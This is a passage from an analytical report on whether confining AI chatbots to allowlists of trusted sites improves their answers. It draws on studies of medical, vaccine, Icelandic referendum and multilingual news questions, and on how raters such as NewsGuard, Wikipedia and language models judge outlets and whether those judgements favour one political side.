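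This result deserves some weight because the test compared a restricted product with recent models that could search openly. OpenEvidence also led among physicians who had no account with it, and on questions from HealthBench, though by less. But the test was not neutral, since all 620 questions came from people who had chosen to use OpenEvidence. The company also ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with it and agreed the plan in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, yet the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations.

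Feng and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they used different questions. The real queries in the Nature Medicine study came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations, and doctors may not take the same problems to both tools. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research centre for medical education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple things like a drug dose, but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. That would fit the German result, since planning cancer treatment is more like seeking a second opinion than looking something up.

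None of the three studies isolates the effect of restricting sources. OpenEvidence has its own model, instructions and layout as well as its own index, and any of them could explain why it did better or worse. The studies do show that a product can restrict itself to good sources and still give worse answers than a general chatbot, which matters more to a doctor choosing a product than the cause does.

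### How much room is left

A list can only correct mistakes that the model would otherwise make, and on some tests models now make almost none. In September 2026, TechTarget reported OpenEvidence's claim that its new model had answered all 660 MedQA questions in a test correctly. The general models in the same comparison scored between 99.1% and 99.7%, so the weakest missed about six questions.

A test of vaccine information from March 2026 is more useful here than exams for doctors, which are not what most patients ask about. For *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) gave four free chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish, using the web versions without logging in, as an ordinary person might. Gemini answered 88 correctly (98%), DeepSeek 87 (97%), Copilot 83 (92%) and ChatGPT 77 (86%).

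Together the four chatbots made 25 mistakes in 360 answers, and Gemini made only two of them. Even a perfect list could not have raised their combined score by more than seven percentage points. The low error rate is consistent with the BMJ Open audit, where vaccines were one of the chatbots' best subjects.

A list might fix some of the mistakes. Five concerned which vaccines Poland requires or recommends, rules that the country revises every year. A model that relies on old pages, whether found online or seen in training, can easily get these rules wrong, and confining it to the current official schedule should prevent that. Five other mistakes concerned COVID-19 vaccines for children, a subject on which Siebielec and Raciborski note a lot of misinformation in Polish. But all four chatbots missed the same question about the chickenpox vaccine, which might mean the question was flawed. The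 questions also dated from May 2025, so a chatbot that used a newer rule could have been marked wrong for a correct answer.

The high scores probably overstate how well these chatbots inform people. The questions came from a public website run by Polish health institutions and may have been in the models' training data. Choosing the right answer from four options is also easier than writing one. When Siebielec and Raciborski asked two open questions, they found the answers correct but vague, and only Copilot named its sources, a mixture of official sites and health news portals.

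On a well-documented subject like vaccines, a list may do more to help readers check answers than to make the answers more accurate. Even that benefit depends on the official pages staying reliable, and a government can rewrite them. A list should help more with rare diseases or alternative cancer treatments, where good pages are scarcer and misleading ones may rank highly. But the approved sites are also most likely to have nothing on those subjects, just as the Japanese chatbots had nothing for half their questions.

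### A test that would settle it

None of these studies combines current models, questions chosen independently of the approved sites, and a full count of refusals. A better test would run one current model with no search, with open search and with search restricted to a list of approved sites. The instructions and the limit on pages would stay the same, so any difference between the two kinds of search would come from the list. Repeating the test with a second list, such as guidelines from another country, would show whether the benefit depends on having exactly the right sites.

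The researchers should collect the questions before anybody chooses the lists. The questions that Feng and colleagues published would be a reasonable starting set for doctors, although they came from OpenEvidence's users. Patients' questions should include awkward ones that official sites tend to ignore, like those that Nishisako and colleagues found on Yahoo. Specialists who hadn't seen the lists would write the correct answers, using whatever evidence they trusted. Each system could give a short recommendation without naming its sources, to make it harder for judges to guess which system had used a list.

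The test would have to be large. If a list raised a strong model's accuracy from 90% to 92%, it would correct only two or three answers in a set of 130, which could easily be chance. Asking the same 130 questions four times doesn't solve this, because a model tends to get the same questions right or wrong each time.

The results should report correct answers, harmless mistakes, dangerous mistakes and refusals separately, because a single accuracy score hides the trade-off between mistakes and refusals. If the score counts refusals as errors, refusing to answer looks as bad as giving dangerous advice. If it leaves them out, a chatbot could score 100% by answering one easy question and refusing the rest. It would also help to ask people what they did after a refusal. Some would call a doctor, but others would probably search the web and find the pages that the list excluded.

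## Whether restriction makes answers about news and politics more reliable

Nobody has yet run that test on medical questions, but a study of political questions in Iceland comes fairly close. Einarsson and colleagues asked an AI system the same questions twice, once with access only to a vetted archive and once with access to the open web, and counted the questions it failed to answer.

The system was for Evrópuvefur, a public service that answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The University of Iceland runs it with state funding, but the government has no say in its answers. It opened in 2011, while Iceland was negotiating to join the EU, and became inactive after the talks stopped in 2013. The university was reviving it for a referendum on August 29, 2026, on whether to resume the talks. Voters said no, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Xinhua's *Icelanders vote against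 resuming EU accession talks* (2026).

### The same questions with an archive and with the web

The service had not yet reopened, so the researchers had no questions from real users. Instead, a model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate, on topics such as Norway's experience outside the EU, the arguments of each side and common misconceptions.

One version of the system could draw on an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the web freely, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. Both used Google's Gemini models.

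Five reviewers judged the answers on seven yes-or-no criteria and flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. The table shows the pass rate for each of four criteria, first across all evaluations and then across only those where the reviewer agreed that the answer addressed the question.

| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
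|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The version with open web search addressed the question far more often than the archive version. Reviewers saw both versions' responses to 179 of the questions. The web version alone addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and the archive version alone did so in eight.

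The archive version's other scores are low mainly because it so often said it didn't have enough information, and such a reply tends to fail several criteria at once. Among the answers that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, and the archive's answers were better written and more often fit to publish. This comparison favours the archive a little, because it leaves out the questions the archive couldn't handle, which may also have been harder for the web version.

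The figures imply that web answers both addressed the question and were nearly ready to publish in about 66% of evaluations, compared with 42% for archive answers. But web answers addressed the question and were unfit to publish in about 26% of evaluations, compared with only 6% for archive answers. Open search therefore produced more good answers and many more bad ones. Which version is better depends on how much harm a bad answer does and whether an editor will read it first.

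### An archive that stopped in 2013

The archive contains nothing about Brexit or the current Icelandic government, because nobody has updated it since 2013. Reviewers also flagged 18 of its cited articles as out of date.

The archive's age probably doesn't explain all the missing answers, though. The archive version failed to answer in 59% of evaluations of questions about positions in the current debate and in 55% of those about historical context, where an old archive should do best. Some of that history may have happened after 2013, but a collection of 670 articles would have gaps even if it were up to date.

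Einarsson and colleagues recommend expanding the archive and keeping it current instead of letting the model fill the gaps. They also suggest letting the web version use the archive. They had deliberately left Evrópuvefur's own site off the list of trusted domains, and reviewers noticed that several web answers cited weaker sources than an Evrópuvefur article on the same subject. A service could search the archive first, search the web only if the archive has nothing, and tell readers which one it used.

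An American test gives some idea of how well an archive works when it covers every question. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-point scale used by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They tested the models that could search the web on more than 6,000 claims. They also gave every model summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a database. They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight, so a model can't score well by recognising only the most common ones.

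Ordinary models with no documents scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and the best reached 0.90 with the summaries. For GPT-4o, web search raised the score by 0.50 and the database added another 0.16. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the gains were 0.35 and 0.24. Open search provided most of the improvement for both models, as it did for GPT-4 in the Japanese cancer study, but the vetted material still helped.

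However, the database had a large advantage because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the models could usually copy the answer. This would help with rumours that fact-checkers have already dealt with, but not with new ones. Models with web search also still had it when they used the database, so the test measured the effect of adding good documents, not of excluding others.

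### What the reviewers objected to

In Iceland, reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web answers they saw (35%). These answers cited about six sources each, so the reviewers flagged roughly one source in ten. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness.

The equivalent figure for the archive was 6%, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Editors had already approved the archive's articles, so reviewers could flag them only for being out of date, not for being untrustworthy. Reviewers couldn't flag web pages for being out of date.

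Reviewers in this study sometimes judged a source untrustworthy for reasons other than false information. In 77 written comments on web sources, the most common complaints were that the page came from a partisan outlet (17 comments) or was an opinion piece (16). In 15 comments, the reviewer wanted the original source instead of a report about it. One reviewer flagged an unfamiliar site while noting that all its information seemed correct. Another took an article's strange layout as a sure sign of unreliability.

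The reviewers were five students with a background in European affairs, three of them studying for master's degrees, and the project paid them about €10 per answer. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. On those 82, reviewers agreed 63% of the time about whether the answer was publishable, and two reviewers each flagged a source in only six. The 35% figure therefore mostly reflects objections made by a single reviewer, and a different five reviewers might have objected to different pages.

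The reviewers' own politics may also have influenced what they flagged. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see reviewers with this background as pro-EU, and the outlet the reviewers flagged most often, the broadcaster Útvarp Saga, openly opposes EU membership. But a reviewer also flagged an article from the European Movement, which supports the EU, for not being neutral.

Even if some flags were unfair, readers would have had trouble guessing which answers had weak sources. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question almost as often as the others (90% against 93%). They did slightly worse on readability and invented content, but those differences could be due to chance. All three differences went the same way, so a larger study might find a weak connection between the quality of an answer and the quality of its sources, but fluent writing is not a dependable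 sign of good sources.

### Naming trusted sites in the prompt

The web version cited these pages even though its prompt listed nearly 100 trusted domains. Einarsson and colleagues tested the list's effect by running all 287 questions again, once with the prompt's section on choosing sources and once without it. Listed domains received 12% of 1,330 citations without the section and 21% of 1,183 with it, so even with it about four in five citations went elsewhere.

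The result applies only to a preference stated in a prompt, because the search software still returned pages from anywhere. It is a good reason not to rely on a prompt, but it isn't evidence against a filter that blocks all other sites, which OpenAI's tool could have applied to a list of this length.

The prompt also allowed other reputable sources when they added something the listed ones lacked, so some of the citations to unlisted sites were allowed by the instructions. Unlisted sites were not necessarily bad, either. The list omitted both the news portal Vísir and RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Together they received 157 citations in the run with the list, all counted as departures from it.

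The list would have made a poor hard filter for this service, which was meant to inform Icelanders about their referendum. It covered EU institutions, Icelandic ministries and official statistics well, but all 11 sites it named as reputable news outlets publish mainly in English. They included Reuters, an Irish fishing paper and European Movement Ireland, which promotes Ireland's ties with the EU. Enforcing the list would have excluded Útvarp Saga, but also RÚV and the main Icelandic newspapers.

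### A political tilt that disappeared

Einarsson and colleagues also measured which way the cited news outlets leaned, using a 2024 national survey that asked Icelanders about their political views and the news they used. For each outlet, they subtracted the share of its audience on the left from the share on the right, so an outlet with 50% of its audience on the right and 20% on the left would score +0.30. The population as a whole scored 0. The researchers then averaged the outlets' scores, counting each outlet once for every time the system cited it.

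This method avoids having anyone judge whether an outlet is biased, but it describes the outlet's audience rather than the article cited. Útvarp Saga and the business paper Viðskiptablaðið have equally right-leaning audiences (+0.64 for both), yet reviewers flagged Útvarp Saga 12 times and flagged none of the 11 citations of Viðskiptablaðið.

The system that the university planned to launch scored +0.17, based on 153 citations of nine outlets. Most of this tilt came from Útvarp Saga, and without it the average would have been about +0.06. The system never cited RÚV in 287 web answers. The same calculation for the prompt test gave a very different result.

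| | System as deployed | Test with the list | Test without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average audience skew | +0.17 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Citations of RÚV | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Citations of Vísir | 33 | 107 | 121 |
| Citations of Útvarp Saga | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The test used the same questions, search tool and main model as the deployed system, and the run with the list used almost the same prompt. Einarsson and colleagues know of only two differences. The deployed system wrote its references into the text of its answers, whereas the test required a separate, structured list of citations and followed the search tool's redirect links to the final pages. The runs were also a few days apart. Nobody knows which of these mattered, or whether some of the difference in results came from how the researchers collected the links.

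An audit of the test version alone would have found a politically balanced system that regularly used the public broadcaster, whereas an audit of the deployed version would have found that it leaned right and did not use the broadcaster. Auditors should therefore test the version the public uses, repeat the test over several weeks, and start again when the operator changes the model, the search tool or even the format of the answers. They should also check whether an average depends on one outlet, as it did here.

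The direction of the political lean isn't the same in other countries either. In the American test, DeVerna and colleagues classified sites by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter, and found that the GPT models with web search mostly cited sites with left-leaning audiences.

### Six chatbots on the day's news

Accuracy may be steadier than the choice of sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots daily from February 9 to 22, 2026. The scores of the best three typically varied by only one or two percentage points from day to day.

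The team, mostly from Stanford University, took each day's stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model turned them into 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. The questions were about details such as a figure or a location, and the chatbots could search the open web. In a separate test, the team put a mistake into 100 of the English questions.

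| Chatbot | All six languages | Hindi | English, with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | Not tested |

Four of the six chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of ordinary questions about events that were often only hours old. This is strong evidence that open search can work well for news. When the researchers turned search off for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%.

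The five answer options made the questions easier, however. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without options, and overall accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't give it options, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience, although newer models may do better.

The researchers could classify 1,497 of the chatbots' wrong answers. In 39% of these, the search had found nothing useful. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer.

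An allowlist could therefore help by removing pages that are close to the right one but wrong in the details, or do harm by removing the only local paper that reported the fact. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test any lists, so their results can't show which effect would be larger. That would depend on how many of the day's stories the approved outlets had covered.

### Questions that contain a mistake

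A list of trusted sites is less likely to help when the question itself contains a mistake. One altered question was about Project 2025, a conservative plan for government from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. It asked what percentage of the plan's policies the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but it came from another group, the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct choice was that there was not enough information, so a chatbot that answered 53% would have been wrong even though its source was reliable.

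All four chatbots in this test did much worse than on ordinary questions, and GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a few web answers in Iceland failed because the question assumed something false, such as that Iceland had adopted a draft constitution from 2011.

Chatbots did much better in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, but fact-checkers had already investigated those stories, so a search could find the correction. Nobody had published a correction of the small changes that Suzgun and colleagues invented.

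The format may also have made the chatbots look worse than they would in conversation. Claude identified the false premise in its reasoning for 78% of the questions but chose the right option for only 46%. If Claude had included the objection in its answer, it would have warned the user. GPT-5 identified only 36% of the false premises, so its users would usually have received no warning. The test covered 100 English questions over four days, which is enough to show a weakness but not to estimate how often it affects real users.

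### What an English-language list would miss

Average accuracy was between 89% and 91% for five of the six BBC services but 79% for Hindi, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The chatbots could read and write Hindi well, but their searches often failed to find the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question based on a BBC Hindi article, which said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the more common figure of 10% to 12%, and it answered 10%. The industry site may have been accurate by its own definition, but the answer didn't match the article.

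For the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site, though it received only 3.1% of the citations. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every language. Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic and found that the larger share of local stories explained only part of the gap.

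English sources don't always lead to wrong answers. Chatbots also relied heavily on them for Russian and Arabic questions, yet answered about as accurately as they did in English. The main facts of a large international story are usually the same in any language. English sources are less useful for local events that few English-language outlets would cover in detail, such as a Lamborghini crash in the Indian city of Kanpur, the subject of one Hindi question.

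A list made up mostly of English-language outlets would therefore do little harm to answers about a summit or a war, but it could make the Hindi problem worse. A search confined to English-language outlets would always miss the Hindi article, which an open search misses only sometimes. The system should then report that it found nothing, as the Icelandic archive version usually did, rather than risk taking the wrong figure from a similar English story.

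An operator that serves several countries probably needs a separate list for each. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a list of 1,397 domains for checking claims in Japan and recommends compiling a new one for any other region. Before using a list, the operator could try it on a few weeks of local news questions in each language and count how many the listed sites can answer.

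The operator should also check that its chatbot can read the outlets on the list. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site without permission. Every question in the Stanford test came from a BBC article, yet Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers. Claude still got 90% of the questions right by using other outlets, but it would have had almost no sources if it had been limited to a short list of respected publishers that block its searches.

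## How sites are rated, and whether the ratings favour one political side

An operator that wants a list of trusted sites can write its own, as the Icelandic project did, or rely on existing judgements. These come from journalists who score sites for a living, institutions that vetted the sites for another purpose, and Wikipedia volunteers who debate them in public. American conservatives say that such ratings favour the left, and right-leaning outlets do get lower scores on average. It is harder to establish whether this is because the raters are biased or because the outlets are less accurate.

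### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's journalists mark each site pass or fail on nine criteria, with no partial credit. The table shows how many points each criterion is worth, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, which the company last updated in April 2026.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
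| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A health site that regularly publishes false claims about vaccines and misrepresents the studies it cites would fail NewsGuard's two heaviest criteria and lose 40 points. If it passed the other seven, it would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". One more failure, even on naming its writers, would lower its score to 55 and change its label to "Proceed with Caution". The site would probably fail the criterion on corrections too, because leaving serious falsehoods uncorrected is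 a reason to fail it. NewsGuard AI has a separate rule against sources that promote provably false claims, so the chatbot should exclude this site whatever its score.

A site can also fall below 60 without publishing anything false. It would score 55 if it issued no corrections, mixed opinion with news, and didn't disclose its owner, label its advertising or say who was in charge. These are real faults, but a reader who hears that a site is "unreliable" will probably assume it gets its facts wrong.

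The rule on corrections may be harder for small sites to meet. NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year, except from sites in their first year. A careful one-person newsletter might go a year without a mistake worth correcting, which a daily newspaper can hardly do. InfluenceWatch reports that right-of-centre critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers, which NewsGuard denies. The corrections rule lends the complaint some support, though it would affect a small left-wing site just as much.

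NewsGuard describes all nine of its criteria as apolitical. It checks factual statements in opinion pieces but says it doesn't mark a site down for its opinions. A partisan site can pass the criterion on news and opinion if it tells readers its political position. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that ordinary readers and experts often consider an outlet's politics when they judge its reliability. It suggests that companies such as NewsGuard leave politics out because looking neutral is good for business.

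Sites that score close to NewsGuard's cutoff of 60 can change category when they are rated again. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* examined ratings from 2019 to 2024 in nine countries and found them fairly stable since 2022 in the United States and four other countries. However, a few heavily shared sites near the cutoff, including Breitbart and the German tabloid Bild, do change category. Fox News has also fallen below the cutoff. News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (2019) reported that the Fox News site had a passing grade despite failing three criteria, but by September 2022 it scored 57.

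Researchers can avoid this problem by using the full score instead of a pass or fail, but a site is either on an allowlist or not. An operator could use the scores to weight its ranking, so that a drop from 61 to 57 would move a site slightly down the results without removing it.

### Borrowing another institution's vetting

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* does not score the sites on its Japanese list. The researchers wanted human checkers to judge claims from AI answers using only accountable sources. They didn't want to choose those sources one by one, so they admitted sites that an outside institution had already vetted.

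| Group | What it lets in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted domain endings | Verified holders of go.jp (national government), lg.jp (local government), ac.jp (universities and similar bodies), co.jp (companies) and or.jp (incorporated organisations) | Individuals, informal groups, and organisations that use an ordinary ending such as .com |
| Press association | 73 organisations listed by the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association | News outlets that the association doesn't list |
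| Stock exchange | 1,029 companies listed in Tokyo | Unlisted companies, unless they use co.jp |
| Wikipedia references | 322 sites that appear at least twice as references on Japanese Wikipedia's pages about politics, incidents, disasters and elections | Sites that appear only once, or only on pages about other subjects |

After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,397 domains. They excluded blogging services because it is often unclear who wrote a post or takes responsibility for it. They also excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have revealed the verdicts that the benchmark was testing. A chatbot operator would probably want to include those two sites.

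Anyone can reproduce this list, and nobody on the team had to decide whether a particular newspaper was trustworthy. But the institutions mostly weren't checking accuracy. The domain registry, for example, confirms only that a company exists. That is enough for one rumour in the benchmark, that the vegan meal in Japan Airlines' business class was a single banana, because the airline should know its own menu. It is a weaker reason to trust a company's claims about how well its product works.

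The choice of institutions can also favour one side of an argument. Twelve of the benchmark's 85 questions were about nuclear energy. For these, the list includes every ministry and any publicly listed power company, but it includes a campaign group without an or.jp address only if Wikipedia's editors have cited it often enough.

The researchers began with just the domain endings and the press association, and added the other two groups after a pilot in which the checkers needed sources that weren't on the list. With the final list, the search found at least one permitted page for all but two of the 1,913 claims, but the checkers could not settle 559 of the claims (29%) from the pages they were given. The list isn't necessarily the reason, because some of those claims may have been too obscure for any site, and the checkers saw at most ten pages per claim.

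YouTube also relies on outside vetting for health videos. It adopted principles published in 2021 by experts convened by the US National Academy of Medicine, which say that credible sources of health information should be science-based, objective, transparent and accountable. Objectivity includes limiting the influence of money and other conflicts of interest. YouTube labels videos from sources that qualify, such as accredited hospitals and public health agencies, and displays them prominently when people search for a health topic. It later let licensed doctors and nurses apply. Like a list of domains, this approach assesses the source rather than each video. It also suits hospitals, which already have accreditors, better than patients' groups, which may know a rare disease well.

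### Wikipedia's list of disputed sources

Wikipedia's editors judge sources by discussing them. When an outlet keeps coming up in disputes, they record the outcome on a public list. They may rate the outlet generally reliable, generally unreliable or something in between. They can also "deprecate" the worst sources, which means that articles should almost never cite them. Editors of the English-language Wikipedia deprecated the Daily Mail in 2017.

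The list has some advantages over a company's ratings. Anyone can read the arguments behind an entry and try to reopen the discussion, and an outlet can have different entries for different subjects. English-language editors have accepted Fox News on many topics while rating it generally unreliable on politics and science. A filter on the whole foxnews.com domain can't make that distinction. But the list covers only sources that editors have argued about, so a site's absence doesn't mean editors judged it unreliable, and the volunteers who join a discussion may not be politically balanced.

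Conservative groups and Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder turned critic, complain that the list approves most large left-leaning outlets and rejects many right-leaning ones. Defenders can point to left-wing sites that editors have also deprecated, such as Occupy Democrats. As with NewsGuard, uneven totals and a few counterexamples can't show whether the editors apply the same standard to both sides.

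### How far the raters agree

If raters with different methods reach the same verdicts, it matters less which one an operator uses. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 sites. These included ratings from NewsGuard and from Media Bias/Fact Check, which reviews at least ten headlines and five stories from each outlet, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

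The raters therefore broadly agreed on which sites were better than others, but they agreed less on how good each site was, as these examples show. Lin and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and NewsGuard allowed them to publish only a few of its ratings.

| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
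| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Newsmax | Not published | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

With NewsGuard's cutoff of 0.60, Fox News would pass on the Ad Fontes scores but fail on those of the other three raters. Common Dreams, a progressive site, would pass easily with Media Bias/Fact Check but come almost last with the fact-checkers. Only 29% of the sites Ad Fontes rated scored below 0.60, compared with 80% of those the fact-checkers rated. This is partly because they rated different sites, and the fact-checkers' 60 sites included many poor ones. But 0.60 also means something different on each scale, so an operator can't apply one rater's cutoff to another's scores.

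More recent research still relies on these ratings. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites evidence that NewsGuard's scores are stable over time and consistent with other sets of ratings. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in their combined score. The ratings could be consistent partly because the journalists, fact-checkers and academics who produce them have similar politics.

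### When models do the rating

A language model can rate thousands of sites in an afternoon, so it could cover the small outlets that no journalist has reviewed. Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate 7,523 news sites from their domain names alone (*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, 2023, later updated with models from 2024). They compared the results with the combined expert ratings from Lin and colleagues.

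The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned the outlets' reputations from much the same training data. If so, checking one model's rating against another's adds less information than it seems to.

The models also did worst on little-known sites, where an operator would most need them. All nine gave a rating for only 41% of the sites. The larger models more often said they didn't know an unpopular site, while the smaller ones tended to rate it anyway and made more errors. Five of the nine confused aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, with the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A model that could read the site should avoid that mistake.

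Newer models match expert ratings better on famous outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between three models' ratings of 27 American outlets and those of Media Bias/Fact Check. The models may have memorised the ratings. GPT-OSS, one of the three, named Media Bias/Fact Check or another of the study's sources in 1.8% of its explanations.

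Using AI models to rate sites doesn't offer a politically neutral alternative either. Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score for each site from the model's, and found that seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning outlets. When they told the models to answer as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning ones. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may appear to lean left because they follow expert opinion, which is closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. That can't fully explain Yang and Menczer's first result, because subtracting the experts' scores should have removed any slant the models had copied from experts.

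### The gap between left and right

Right-leaning outlets tend to receive lower ratings, as *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) reports. This difference is the starting point for the charge that ratings are biased, which lies behind the US government's dispute with NewsGuard. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.93 between conservative lean and quality, but that figure compares the average news shared on seven social media platforms, so it doesn't show how closely an individual outlet's politics predicts its score.

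The political right also links to lower-rated sites than the left in several other countries, and when sites are rated by a database other than NewsGuard. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the right on Twitter linked to sources with lower NewsGuard scores than the left did in all six countries where it had scores, including Germany, France and Italy. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* used a separate database to check the links American politicians posted. Between 2016–2018 and 2020–2022, the share leading to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% to 11.3% for Republicans and fell from 0.8% to 0.3% for Democrats.

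NewsGuard also rates some left-leaning outlets as unreliable. *MurkySky* (2025), a study of the social network Bluesky that used NewsGuard's ratings, lists MSNBC and Daily Kos among the most popular unreliable sources. NewsGuard defends itself against the charge of bias by noting that it rates the Daily Caller above Daily Kos and Fox News above MSNBC. Lin and colleagues' combined rating, which excludes NewsGuard's scores, supports only the first comparison. It gives the Daily Caller 0.47 and Daily Kos 0.41, but Fox News 0.53 and MSNBC 0.59.

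The gap may exist because the raters or their criteria are unfair to right-leaning outlets, because those outlets publish more falsehoods, or partly for both reasons. Neutrally worded criteria could also lower right-leaning outlets' scores more in practice, for instance if more of the popular ones mix opinion with news.

### What balanced panels of laypeople show

Comparing NewsGuard with other professional raters can't separate these explanations, because the professionals may share a bias. Researchers have therefore asked ordinary people from both parties to rate the same sites. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, for example, surveyed 970 Americans. It averaged the ratings separately for those who preferred the Democrats and those who preferred the Republicans, then averaged the two results, so that each party had equal weight however many of its supporters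 took part.

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, used this kind of rating to study 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. They chose 20 mainstream, 20 highly partisan and 20 fake news sites, according to Mosleh (2024) in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the sites, as did politically balanced groups of laypeople. By either set of ratings, people who had used a Trump hashtag shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as people who had used a Biden one.

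If the fact-checkers' politics had produced the gap, it should have shrunk when Republicans supplied half the rating. Democrats might still have dragged the average down by rating right-wing sites very harshly, but Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that Trump supporters also shared more links to sites that Republican-only panels considered untrustworthy. This is good evidence that bias against conservatives doesn't explain the whole gap.

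However, it is stronger evidence about the worst sites than about those near a cutoff. A third of the 60 sites published fake news, and people of any party can recognise some of those. Laypeople may also judge a site mainly by whether they have heard of it, which would count against small outlets however accurate they are.

Republicans and experts disagree much more about well-known outlets. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the 27 American outlets in their study with a survey of how much people trusted each one. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans, who tended to put more trust in outlets the experts rated lower. With so few outlets, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but Republicans clearly didn't share the experts' ranking.

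The two results are compatible, because Republicans may agree with experts that sites full of invented stories are bad, yet distrust much of the mainstream press that experts rate highly. Trust isn't a measure of accuracy, so this disagreement doesn't show that the experts are wrong. The figure for Independents is also evidence against the idea that expert ratings just reflect Democratic opinion. In Germany, the experts' ratings had almost no correlation (−0.08) with those of people who reject mainstream media, which suggests that attitudes to established institutions matter as well as political leaning.

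### Judging posts instead of outlets

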